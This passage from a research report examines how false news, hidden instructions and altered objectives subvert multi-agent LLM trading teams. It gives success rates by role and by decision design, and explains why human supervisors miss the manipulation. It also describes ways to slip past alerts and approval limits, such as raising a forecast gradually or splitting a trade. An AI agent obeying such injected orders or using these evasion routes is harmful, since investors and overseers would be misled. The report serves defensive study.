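Some decisions also change by chance. When Na and colleagues repeated their GPT-4.1 attacks on 50 of the decisions, one in ten pairs of repetitions differed by more than about 11 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between attacks is weak evidence that one works better than the other. They did not repeat the runs without an attack, so their count of successful attacks includes any decisions that would have changed to the target anyway.

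### Five attacks on four roles

| Role attacked | What the attacker changed | Success, sell target | Success, buy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | One article in ten, replaced with false news | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | One post in ten, with hidden instructions added | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Its instructions, so that it argued for the target whatever the evidence | 41.9% | 53.3% |
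| Trader | Its instructions, so that it acted against the evidence | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Its input, with a false order to suspend the risk rules and favour the target | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The attacks differed in method and in the access they required, so these figures do not show that a risk manager is four or five times as easy to deceive as a news analyst. The news analyst received false facts, while the risk manager received an order, which is closer to prompt injection. Anyone who can publish online might get a false article to the news analyst, but changing the researcher's instructions means tampering with the team itself.

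The risk manager also made the final decision in this team. A news analyst's error becomes a trade only if it influences the researchers, the trader and the risk manager, whereas nobody reviews the risk manager's decision. Na and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of roles. They conclude only that giving one agent both the safety check and the final decision lets a single attack defeat both. A false order would not change a fixed limit in ordinary software, such as the 50% cap in the worked example.

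The attack on the trader had low success rates partly because of how Na and colleagues counted. The attack changed the trader's objective to doing the opposite of the clean decision. "Hold" has no opposite, so they excluded days when the clean decision was "hold". The attack could therefore succeed only by turning a purchase into a sale or a sale into a purchase, while the other attacks could also succeed by changing a "hold". The researchers suggest that the honest risk manager may also have blocked some of the trader's bad proposals, but they did not test this.

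More false news helped the attacker, but the gains shrank after 40% of the articles were false. With a buy target, the success rate rose from 19.1% at 10% false articles to 28.4% at 40% and 30.6% at 80%. Sua and colleagues saw a similar pattern with planted posts.

The team's existing view of the asset made a larger difference. In the clean run, the team sold Tesla on 45 of 61 days and never bought it. False good news at the 10% level made it buy on only 4.9% of days. The team usually bought Microsoft even without the attack. On the 22 days when it didn't, the same false news made it buy on 12 (54.5%), though this is a small sample.

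The persuasive researcher was the only attacker with a clearly higher success rate for buying than for selling. Na and colleagues attribute this to the team's general optimism, which made it more receptive to bullish arguments. They also use that optimism to explain why the news, social media and trader attacks did slightly worse with a buy target, arguing that when an optimistic team declines to buy, it has strong reasons not to. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to test because they use the same optimism to explain opposite results. The differences of three to six points in those other attacks could also be due to chance.

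### Four ways to combine three opinions

For the comparison of designs, Na and colleagues used only a market analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst. They combined the analysts' work in four ways:

- In the vote, each analyst recommends an action and the majority decides.
- With peer revision, each analyst revises its report after reading the others', and the system averages the revised reports.
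- In the chain, each analyst passes its work to the next before the final decision.
- In the coordinator design, one agent averages the three reports and decides.

The table shows the success rates on GPT-4.1. The news attack used false articles, the social media attack used hidden instructions, and the market attack altered the analyst's objective.

| Analyst attacked and target | Vote | Peer revision | Chain | Coordinator |
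|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Social media, sell | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Market, sell | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| News, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Social media, buy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Market, buy | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

When attackers wanted a sale, the vote was the safest design and the coordinator the weakest, whichever analyst they targeted. When they wanted a purchase, the vote was weakest against false news and hidden instructions. The chain did badly against all three buy attacks, which is consistent with the Agent-in-the-Middle tests, where a chain was easier to subvert than a fully connected team.

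Na and colleagues summarise the order they would expect with a score for how well a false signal survives:

**score = (1 − p) / (1 + k)**

Here k is the number of extra stages at which the team combines or revises reports before deciding, and p is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it doesn't. The coordinator design scores 1, the chain 1/2, peer revision 1/3 and the vote 0. The formula assumes that each extra stage weakens a false report's influence and that voting eliminates it.

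They devised the score after seeing the results, so its fit to them is weak evidence. Averaged over all the attacks, designs with higher scores tended to have higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. But each correlation is based on four designs, and across 240 separate results the rank correlation was only 0.18.

### How one false vote completes a majority

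With three voters, two votes make a majority. A compromised analyst that votes to buy needs one more vote, so the attack succeeds if either honest analyst also wants to buy and fails if neither does.

More generally, suppose a team has n voters, of which f are compromised and vote for the target. If h honest voters also choose the target, the attack succeeds when:

**h + f > n/2**

This explains the buy results. At least one honest analyst already voted to buy on 44.6% of attackable days, and false news succeeded on 44.2%. The attacked analyst must therefore have voted to buy almost every time its vote could decide the outcome, even though only a tenth of its articles were false. The social media attack exceeded 44.6%, perhaps because it left a different pair of analysts honest.

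With two compromised analysts, the attacker no longer needs an honest analyst's vote. The success rate rose to 68.7% for both the news and social media attacks. It would have been 100% if both compromised analysts had always voted to buy, so evidently they did not. Altering an analyst's objective worked much less well under voting, succeeding 9.5% of the time with one compromised analyst and 12.9% with two. The same attack on the market analyst succeeded 61.6% of the time when a coordinator read its report. Presumably a report can favour buying enough to sway a coordinator even when the analyst would not vote to buy.

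The vote resisted sell attacks well because the honest analysts were reluctant to sell. In the clean run, the voting team sold once, bought 11 times and held 293 times. Honest analysts therefore rarely joined a compromised analyst in voting to sell, and false news succeeded on only two of the 304 attackable days (0.7%). In a falling market where honest analysts often disagreed about selling, the same rule could fail as it did for purchases.

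Adding honest analysts would weaken the attack, provided they judge independently. Suppose each honest analyst has a 25% chance of voting to buy on a given day. In a team of three, one compromised analyst that always votes to buy raises the chance of a purchase from 16% to 44%. In a team of five, it raises the chance from 10% to 26%. The effect is still large because honest analysts are often split closely enough for one vote to change the outcome.

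### The limit on counting votes

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no voting rule can remove the threshold if it uses only the final answers and treats all voters and all answers alike. If two of five voters are compromised, the rule should pick the answer that the three honest voters gave. If three are compromised, the count is again three to two, but with the answers swapped. Because the rule treats voters and answers alike, it must again pick the majority's answer, which is now false. Removing the threshold requires more information, such as the reasons behind each vote.

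The paper also tests how sharp the threshold is by giving some of five agents a misleading suggestion about the answer. On school mathematics problems, a vote among Llama 3.3 70B agents was right 96.0% of the time with two misled agents and 19.4% with three. With Qwen3-30B agents, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 92.2%, apparently because many of them ignored the suggestion. A majority of compromised agents is dangerous only if they vote as the attacker wants, as the altered market objective also showed.

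A team can have a similar threshold without a formal vote. Ko and colleagues found one when three of the five agents advising a single decision-maker were false.

### What the Byzantine generals can and cannot guarantee

Everyone in these trading teams accepts a single count of the votes. Agreement is harder when members only exchange messages, because a liar can tell different colleagues different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many liars such a group can tolerate.

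In the Byzantine Generals Problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee that loyal lieutenants act alike and obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 2 may be lying, or the commander may have given them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat must retreat. If the commander is a traitor and gives them different orders, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

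Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order he received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and share the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. Unforgeable signatures remove this requirement, because lieutenants who compare their orders can see that the commander signed two different ones.

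The bound applies to a trading team whose agents must reach a common decision by messaging one another. It is less relevant when trusted software counts each vote once. Then 2f + 1 voters can tolerate f liars, so three can tolerate one, but only if the honest voters agree. The honest analysts in Na and colleagues' voting team often disagreed.

Lamport and colleagues observed that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost equally split, and argued that neither decision could then be called bad. This is less reassuring for investors, because if one honest analyst wants to buy, another wants to hold, and a false story tips the vote towards buying, the purchase may be a serious mistake.

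The bound also ensures only that honest agents agree, not that they are right. Suppose four honest analysts all read the same planted article and vote to buy. They meet every condition of the theorem, but they agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues noted that their method can ensure that every processor uses the same reading from a measuring device, but the reading may still be wrong if the device is faulty. They recommended using several separate devices for important inputs.

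Sharing a source also removes much of the benefit of voting. *Minority Sentinel* notes that the usual argument for majority voting assumes that voters err independently. If three analysts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they all rely on the same article and are right or wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one analyst.

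The theorem also assumes that loyal members carry out the procedure correctly, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Even with no liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. Adding liars mostly prevented agreement instead of steering the group to a bad number. Both models are small, and stronger ones may do better, but a designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software run the procedure.

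### Is a team safer than one agent?

On GPT-4.1, every team was safer than a single agent with the same information. Across the three buy attacks, the attacker succeeded on average 70.2% of the time against the single agent, 48.1% against the chain, 39.5% against the coordinator, 35.0% against the vote and 29.1% against peer revision.

Part of the gap arises because altering one analyst's objective leaves the team with two honest analysts, while doing the same to a single agent compromises the only decision-maker. Na and colleagues report one figure for the single agent, 70.2%, pooled across attacks, so we can't tell how much of it came from altering the objective and how much from false news or hidden instructions.

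The results for Qwen were less regular. The single agent's rate was 87.9%, and the teams' averages ranged from 60.1% with a vote to 82.2% with a coordinator. Qwen chose to buy so often that its coordinator team had only 45 days on which a buy attack was possible. The rates are therefore based on few decisions, which may be unusual.

Peer revision also did worse than a coordinator on Qwen when the attacker used false news to cause a sale. The attack succeeded 29.0% of the time with peer revision and 16.7% with a coordinator. Reading the false report apparently led some honest analysts to adopt it, as happened with the fundamentals analyst in the worked example, so designers can't assume that another round of discussion will reduce the effect of false information.

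Under other kinds of attack, a team can be less safe than a single agent. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied harmful requests from users. A single agent running on GPT-4o completed 10.0% of harmful browser tasks, while a team with four specialists completed 31.0%. Each specialist received one small step that looked harmless on its own, such as filling in a form. But a team made up of a coordinator and one general-purpose assistant completed only 5.0%.

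Dividing a task among agents can hide that it is harmful, because an agent needs to see the whole task to recognise the harm. But dividing the work also makes a false report less dangerous when other agents have separate evidence and a real say in the decision.

### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack that often succeeds may still cause only a small financial loss. Na and colleagues calculated what would happen to a $100,000 portfolio if an attack changed the decision on one day and every other decision stayed the same. The table shows results averaged across buy and sell targets.

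| Attack | Success rate | Average change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Compromised risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Compromised trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The compromised risk manager changed twice as many decisions as the persuasive researcher but cost less per attempt. The compromised trader even made money on average because of a few days with large gains, although its median successful attempt lost $85.

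The zeros come partly from the rules of the simulation. The portfolio was either fully invested in one asset or entirely in cash, so changing "hold" to "buy" had no effect when the team already owned the asset, nor did changing "hold" to "sell" when it didn't. The same changes could matter in a real portfolio with adjustable positions.

The median can also be zero when most successful attacks had an effect, because some changes made money and others lost it. With a sell target, the compromised risk manager succeeded about 215 times, and at least 112 of those successes must have turned a purchase into a sale, which always changes what the portfolio holds at the end of the day. Every success by the compromised trader was a reversal of this kind, which probably explains why its median is the only one that isn't zero.

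Na and colleagues found that the buy attacks did more damage when they ran for the whole quarter. They compared each team with an investor who bought the asset and kept it. The figures are for GPT-4.1 and give each team's return minus that investor's, in percentage points, averaged over the five assets.

| Design | Clean run | False news | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
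| Peer revision | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| Coordinator | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Chain | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

The designs against which false news succeeded more often also lost more points, but similar success rates sometimes led to very different losses. False news succeeded at nearly the same rate against the vote and the chain (44.2% and 41.6%), but the voting team lost 12 points and the chain only 5. Hidden instructions succeeded more often against the coordinator team than against peer revision, yet the coordinator team lost less (1.45 points, compared with 6.46).

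The voting team probably lost so much because the attacks made it buy assets it had avoided in the clean run. The portfolios started in cash, and in the clean run this team decided to buy only 11 times, almost always Apple or Nvidia. Its lead over the buy-and-keep investor therefore seems to have come mostly from staying out of assets whose prices fell. Under attack, it ended up with roughly the same return as that investor. If prices had risen that quarter, the same purchases could have looked like an improvement.

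## Why can the people in charge miss it for a time?

A supervisor of the portfolio team can check its results, its final recommendations, the messages between its agents, or the original sources the analysts read. A false report can escape notice in any of them.

### Results take years to reveal a bad holding

Suppose a false story persuades the team to buy a share that loses money on average. Its average yearly return relative to cash, μ, is negative, and its volatility is σ. The supervisor sees only the returns and wants to know when they are bad enough to rule out bad luck.

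After T years, the average of the yearly returns has a standard error of σ/√T, which is roughly how far it tends to lie from the true μ. By a common rule of thumb, an average counts as different from zero once it is two standard errors away. A loss reaches that point when its size equals 2σ/√T, which rearranges to:

**T = (2σ/μ)²**

The table gives the times for a share with a volatility of 20%.

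| Average loss per year | Time to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2% | 400 years |
| 6% | 44 years |
| 10% | 16 years |
| 20% | 4 years |
| 40% | 1 year |

These times are optimistic, because the measured loss has only a 50% chance of passing the mark by then. The supervisor would need about 90 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6% loss.

The size of the holding doesn't affect how hard the loss is to detect. If the share is a fraction w of the portfolio and the rest is cash, the portfolio loses wμ a year with a volatility of wσ, so w cancels out of the ratio of loss to volatility. A risk manager that halves the position therefore halves the loss but leaves it just as hard to detect. Checking the returns daily instead of yearly doesn't help either. It gives more observations, but each contains a smaller loss relative to its noise, and the two effects cancel.

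The formula assumes that the average return and volatility stay constant, that each return is independent of the last, and that the supervisor knows the volatility. Few planted stories would last 44 years, so the team would probably sell the share before the results showed a problem.

A share with a yearly volatility of 20% typically moves about 1.3% in a day, so a sudden 10% fall, by contrast, stands out at once. But the supervisor still can't tell from the fall why the team owned the share.

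The supervisor can detect the loss sooner by comparing the share with those of similar companies. If the difference between their returns has a volatility of only 10%, the 6% loss takes 11 years to show instead of 44. If the attacker has misled the team about ten unrelated shares of equal size, their combined loss takes between four and five years to show. Real shares tend to fall together, so the loss would take longer to show in practice.

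False volatility is much easier to catch. In the worked example, the attacker reported a volatility of 14% when the true figure was 20%. Volatility measured from n daily returns has a standard error of about σ/√(2n), so the six-point gap reaches two standard errors after about 22 trading days.

The false return in that example might never show up as a loss, because the oversized holding made money on average. For most kinds of attack in Na and colleagues' simulations, the median cost of a successful attack was zero.

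### A good summary can leave out the doubtful part

The supervisor could read the coordinator's recommendations instead of waiting for results. Suppose the news analyst reports that a company has won a large contract, citing one anonymous post, and the market analyst objects that the share price hasn't moved. The coordinator might then recommend a 44% holding "because the earnings outlook has improved". This recommendation is clear and is consistent with most of the reports, but it omits the contract, the anonymous post and the objection, so the supervisor has no specific claim to check.

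*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Rahman and colleagues found that their money-transfer system's final answers usually hid the manipulation.

Showing people how an agent reached its answer may not help them notice that the answer is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to judge whether a web-searching agent had answered questions correctly. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. Each figure comes from only about 23 judgements, and the two formats were used with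 different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A poisoned team also follows a reasonable process, so a supervisor who checks only that each step took place would find nothing missing.

A supervisor who asks the agents to explain themselves may not learn what influenced them. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied agents making risky decisions in pairs. The agents' judgements of who was responsible had little connection with how much they had compromised, and the paper warns against relying on such reports for oversight.

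### A correct decision can leave a false claim in the records

Checking whether the recommendation was right can also give false reassurance. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on medical and disaster-response questions. They divided the true facts among the agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false facts to the information all the agents shared. They then scored each team on whether it answered the question correctly, whether it identified the unreliable agent, and whether its final information was accurate and complete.

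Across seven models and three sets of questions, the teams answered 64.7% of questions correctly, but their final information scored 43.1% and they identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. A better model didn't remove the gap between the answer and information scores. On one set of medical questions, teams running on GPT-5 answered 86.2% correctly, but their final information scored only 33.2%.

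Many correct answers did not depend on the false facts. The researchers found false facts in 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct medical answers and in 61% to 72% of the explanations for wrong ones.

The false facts did more harm when the teams' information was used for more than answering the original question. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but the team's information still included false facts, and had a model write a full diagnosis and treatment plan from that information. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one written from the true facts, though some of those differences may be ordinary variation.

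The low information scores reflect missing facts as well as false ones. On one set of medical questions, GPT-4o scored 88% when it had all the true facts together, 58% when the researchers divided them among honest agents, and 27% when they added the false material. About half of the drop therefore happened without any deception.

Suppose a team of trading agents receives a false report that one of Apple's suppliers is about to fail. The team might rightly decide to hold its Apple shares that day for unrelated reasons, and a supervisor who reviewed the decision would approve it. If the report stayed in the team's shared memory, it could cause a bad trade a month later, when the team considered buying the supplier's shares.

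### Agreement looks like confirmation

People find a recommendation more convincing when they are told that all three analysts agree. Agents can mistake copies of one report for independent evidence, and people seem to make the same mistake.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people make 50 predictions about whether strangers earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or wanted a second date. Participants answered, read advice from AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. The table shows how often the 89 people with three advisers kept a correct answer when most advisers were wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when most were right.

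| Prediction | Kept a correct answer, advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer, one adviser dissenting | Corrected a wrong answer, advisers unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer, one adviser dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Advisers changed more minds when they were unanimous, whether they were right or wrong. One dissenting adviser kept people from abandoning many correct answers, but also made them less willing to accept good advice. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't choose when the advisers would agree, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways, such as by being more misleading to everyone.

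In a poisoned team, the analysts may agree only because one of them won over the others, and people can find agreement that forms gradually in this way persuasive. In a study by Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people discussed factual claims and policy questions with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, a single agent disagreed with the participant at first, and the other two later joined it. On factual claims, participants in that condition ended up more confident than those who faced only one dissenter throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. However, some participants became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation.

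A supervisor who reads a discussion in which one analyst slowly wins over the others could take it for careful deliberation. Lee and Lee call this danger "trust laundering", because repetition leads people to trust a claim.

### There are too many messages to read

A supervisor may not have time to read the agents' messages, which contain details that the summary omits, including the disputed claim and any objections. Suppose a team follows 500 shares and its agents send 12 messages a day about each, or 6,000 in total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval experiment in which people took a median of 33 seconds to review a request, even with the evidence organised for them. At that rate, reading one day's messages would take 55 hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that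 about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in an incident, not involving poisoning, at OpenAI that July.

People also miss errors in much shorter records. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, twelve people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three then found the correct answer.

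The errors people miss tend to be those that set off no alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 10 of 36 such defects in the first round. They fixed 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A planted earnings figure would be a similar error, since it can have the right format, come from the right analyst and stay within every limit.

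*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to communication poisoning, in which people worked with a single compromised agent. The 303 participants did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of résumés, one of which contained a hidden note that manipulated the agent. Across nine such scenarios, 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they concentrated on how the agent worked and trusted what it told them.

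None of these experiments tested people supervising a team of agents whose messages contained false information. A professional investor with money at stake might be more careful than a volunteer, but would also have more to read and need to stay alert for months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that realistic evidence on human oversight is generally scarce and that most of the research is either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks.

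### Approval can become a habit

Agents can trade faster than a person can read, so many designs require a supervisor's approval before an agent acts. The supervisor can then stop a bad trade, but only if they examine the request.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Asking for approval therefore stopped most of the unwanted actions, but was far from reliable.

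People who approve agents' actions at work describe becoming less careful over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. The study covered only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often approval works.

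A request to buy $187,500 worth of a company's shares shows the supervisor clearly what the action will do. But the supervisor also needs to know that the purchase depends on one anonymous post, and the request may not include that.

### The original source can itself be false

A supervisor who opens the article behind a claim can check whether the news analyst reported the article accurately. This would expose a compromised analyst that invented a story, or an attacker who changed 3% to 12% on the way to the coordinator. To expose source poisoning, where the article itself is false, the supervisor needs separate evidence, such as a statement from the company.

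People who read the cited source also can't tell from it what the analyst left out. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study reported being able to check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. A compromised analyst could exploit this by citing three genuine articles that favour a purchase and ignoring ten that don't.

Checking every source would take much of the time that the team was supposed to save, so a supervisor has to choose which claims to check. The supervisor has little basis for choosing if the recommendation doesn't mention the claims behind it.

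### What the finance industry expects of human overseers

These difficulties matter because someone has to answer for the investment. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a blog post from a professional association for investment managers, discusses a proposal for about 50 agents that criticise and vote on one another's work, with a human overseer. The post warns that agents running on the same model may appear to scrutinise one another while converging on the first plausible answer. It argues that such systems are least reliable when markets are under stress, and concludes that the human overseer can't yet be a passive safeguard.

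The post gives its author's opinion, and CFA Institute is not a regulator. It refers to the EU's AI Act and says that European regulators want investment decisions made with AI to be explainable and attributable to a responsible party. A firm could make its trades attributable by naming a manager who approves each one. Explaining a poisoned trade is harder if that manager sees only the coordinator's summary, because an honest explanation would have to include the false claim and its source.

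### Ways to make oversight more useful

Human oversight should work better when the supervisor doesn't have to reconstruct what happened from a summary or a long log. Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting requests by having 80 volunteers each approve or reject 12 of them. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor a file that an earlier step had filled with private data.

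| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

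Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the evidence seemed to help further, by 7.9 percentage points over the full log after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either format. The sample is small, but a false claim that passes through several analysts would create the same kind of connection.

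Source links can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface linked each requirement to the agent's evidence. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with it, compared with 35 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the interface, compared with 3.6 without it.

The system could alert the supervisor to sudden changes in an agent's forecast. If the news analyst's forecast jumps from 3% to 12% overnight, the supervisor could then read the source before the team trades. Some alerts would be false alarms, because uncorrupted forecasts also jump when companies publish results. An attacker could avoid the alert by raising the forecast one point a week for nine weeks.

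The timing of an alert may matter too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it suggests that a warning should appear with the suspicious claim rather than in a general reminder.

Rerunning the decision without the suspect message shows how much the decision depended on it. In the worked example, the forecasts of 4%, 12% and 5% led to a 44% holding. Without the news report, the other two forecasts average 4.5% and the holding falls to 28%. The supervisor learns that 16 percentage points of the portfolio depend on one report, without waiting years for the results.

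The replay has to remove copies of the claim as well. When the fundamentals analyst followed the news report and raised its forecast to 9%, the holding reached 52%. Removing only the news report lowers the holding to 41%, because the analyst's forecast still reflects the story. The holding returns to 28% only if the system also reruns that analyst without the report. If the agents are language models, the system should also run each version several times to allow for random variation in their outputs. Even then, a replay shows how much a report influenced the decision but not whether it was true, because an honest report of important news would also change the decision.

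Finally, the supervisor's approval could be required only for large trades. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone, so that people review only those that matter. The cost formula from the worked example supports this for portfolios, since one error of 20 percentage points costs ten times as much as ten errors of two points in unrelated shares.

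Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions, though. Ting Yan also tested a system in which people set rules in advance for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but participants let through about 60% of the unwanted actions, explicitly approving nearly all of them. The systems differed in several ways, so having fewer requests may not have caused the worse result.

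A system that requires approval for large single trades also needs a limit on the total of recent trades. Suppose the threshold is $100,000 and the false news report leads to an extra $187,500 of buying. That would require approval as one purchase, but not as three purchases of $62,500. The supervisor would catch the three smaller purchases only if the system added up recent trades in the same share.

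## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and could it spread through a market?

Language-model agents already trade with real money, and false news has moved markets several times. But none of the events below involved a portfolio loss that began with a false message between agents. Harm could also spread between firms without any message, because one firm's trades move prices, which other firms' agents treat as evidence.

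### How much real money do teams of agents manage?

By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study by Wang and Saxena. The figure doesn't show how much money those accounts hold or how many use a team of agents.

The popularity of published team designs among programmers doesn't mean that anyone trades with them. TradingAgents has over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Wang and Saxena checked the released code of seven trading designs, including TradingAgents, and found that none could send an order to a broker, so anyone who wanted to trade real money would have to add that function.

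Jia and colleagues connected their system to a broker, using an account with simulated money. From 11 March to 28 August 2026, the account gained 34.5%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 14.4%. At one point the account was down 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund. Automatic substitutes replaced the agents' reports throughout, so these results come from a formula that buys recent winners. When a replay let the economic agent set the cash reserve, the agent chose 5% on nearly every date, and a rule that always kept 5% in cash earned a similar return.

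Large institutions could give teams of agents far more money to manage. In the research paper *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), Andrew Ang, Nazym Azimbayev and Andrey Kim propose using 44 agents to divide an institution's money among 18 types of asset. All three co-founded the company Altbridge and may have a commercial interest in the idea. They present a single run, from March 2026, which they say illustrates the process but is not evidence of good performance.

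That run suggests a false claim would do the most damage if it misled the agent that classifies the state of the economy. That agent relies partly on web searches, and every asset-class agent relies on its verdict. A false return forecast for a single type of asset would probably matter less, because only five of the 21 competing portfolio methods belong to the group built around return forecasts, and together they received 19.5% of the weight in the final mix. Ang and colleagues also worry that agents running on the same language model may share its errors, which would turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet".

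### A false accusation on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests closer to a real deployment. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, used an internal platform to post on a forum, exchange private messages and trade goods. The agents ran on several models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, and had built up reputations and weeks of history. The platform was isolated from the outside world, and the researchers carried out the attacks.

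In one test, the attacker got an agent to post a false accusation against another agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details, and one agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

The agents in the story experiment mostly repeated a false account, whereas these agents added new false evidence. But Microsoft Research doesn't compare this post with an ordinary one, and commenting on a claim is different from making a decision based on it. The 299 comments are therefore better evidence of how much attention the claim attracted than of how many agents believed it.

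Checking with colleagues could also fail. In another test, three accounts controlled by the attacker contacted the same agent and named one another as people who could confirm the story. Many agents targeted this way complied, and some disclosed private information. In a third test, an honest agent rewrote the attacker's request in its own words before sending it on, so the recipient saw no trace of the attacker. A portfolio team that records only the last sender of each claim would likewise be unable to trace the claim to its origin.

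A few agents began posting warnings without being told to, and others later echoed the wording of one warning when they refused attacks that had previously worked. The source doesn't give success rates from before and after, so it is unclear how much protection the warnings provided.

### The nearest events in real markets

The table compares the accusation test with four market events, using the figures in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*.

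| Event | False information? | Language-model agents exchanging it? | Financial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Yes | No | $2.2 billion of market value lost in 16 minutes |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | No | No | Nearly $1 trillion of market value lost within minutes, then a recovery |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | No | More than $460 million lost by one firm |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Yes | No | $136 billion of market value lost in minutes |
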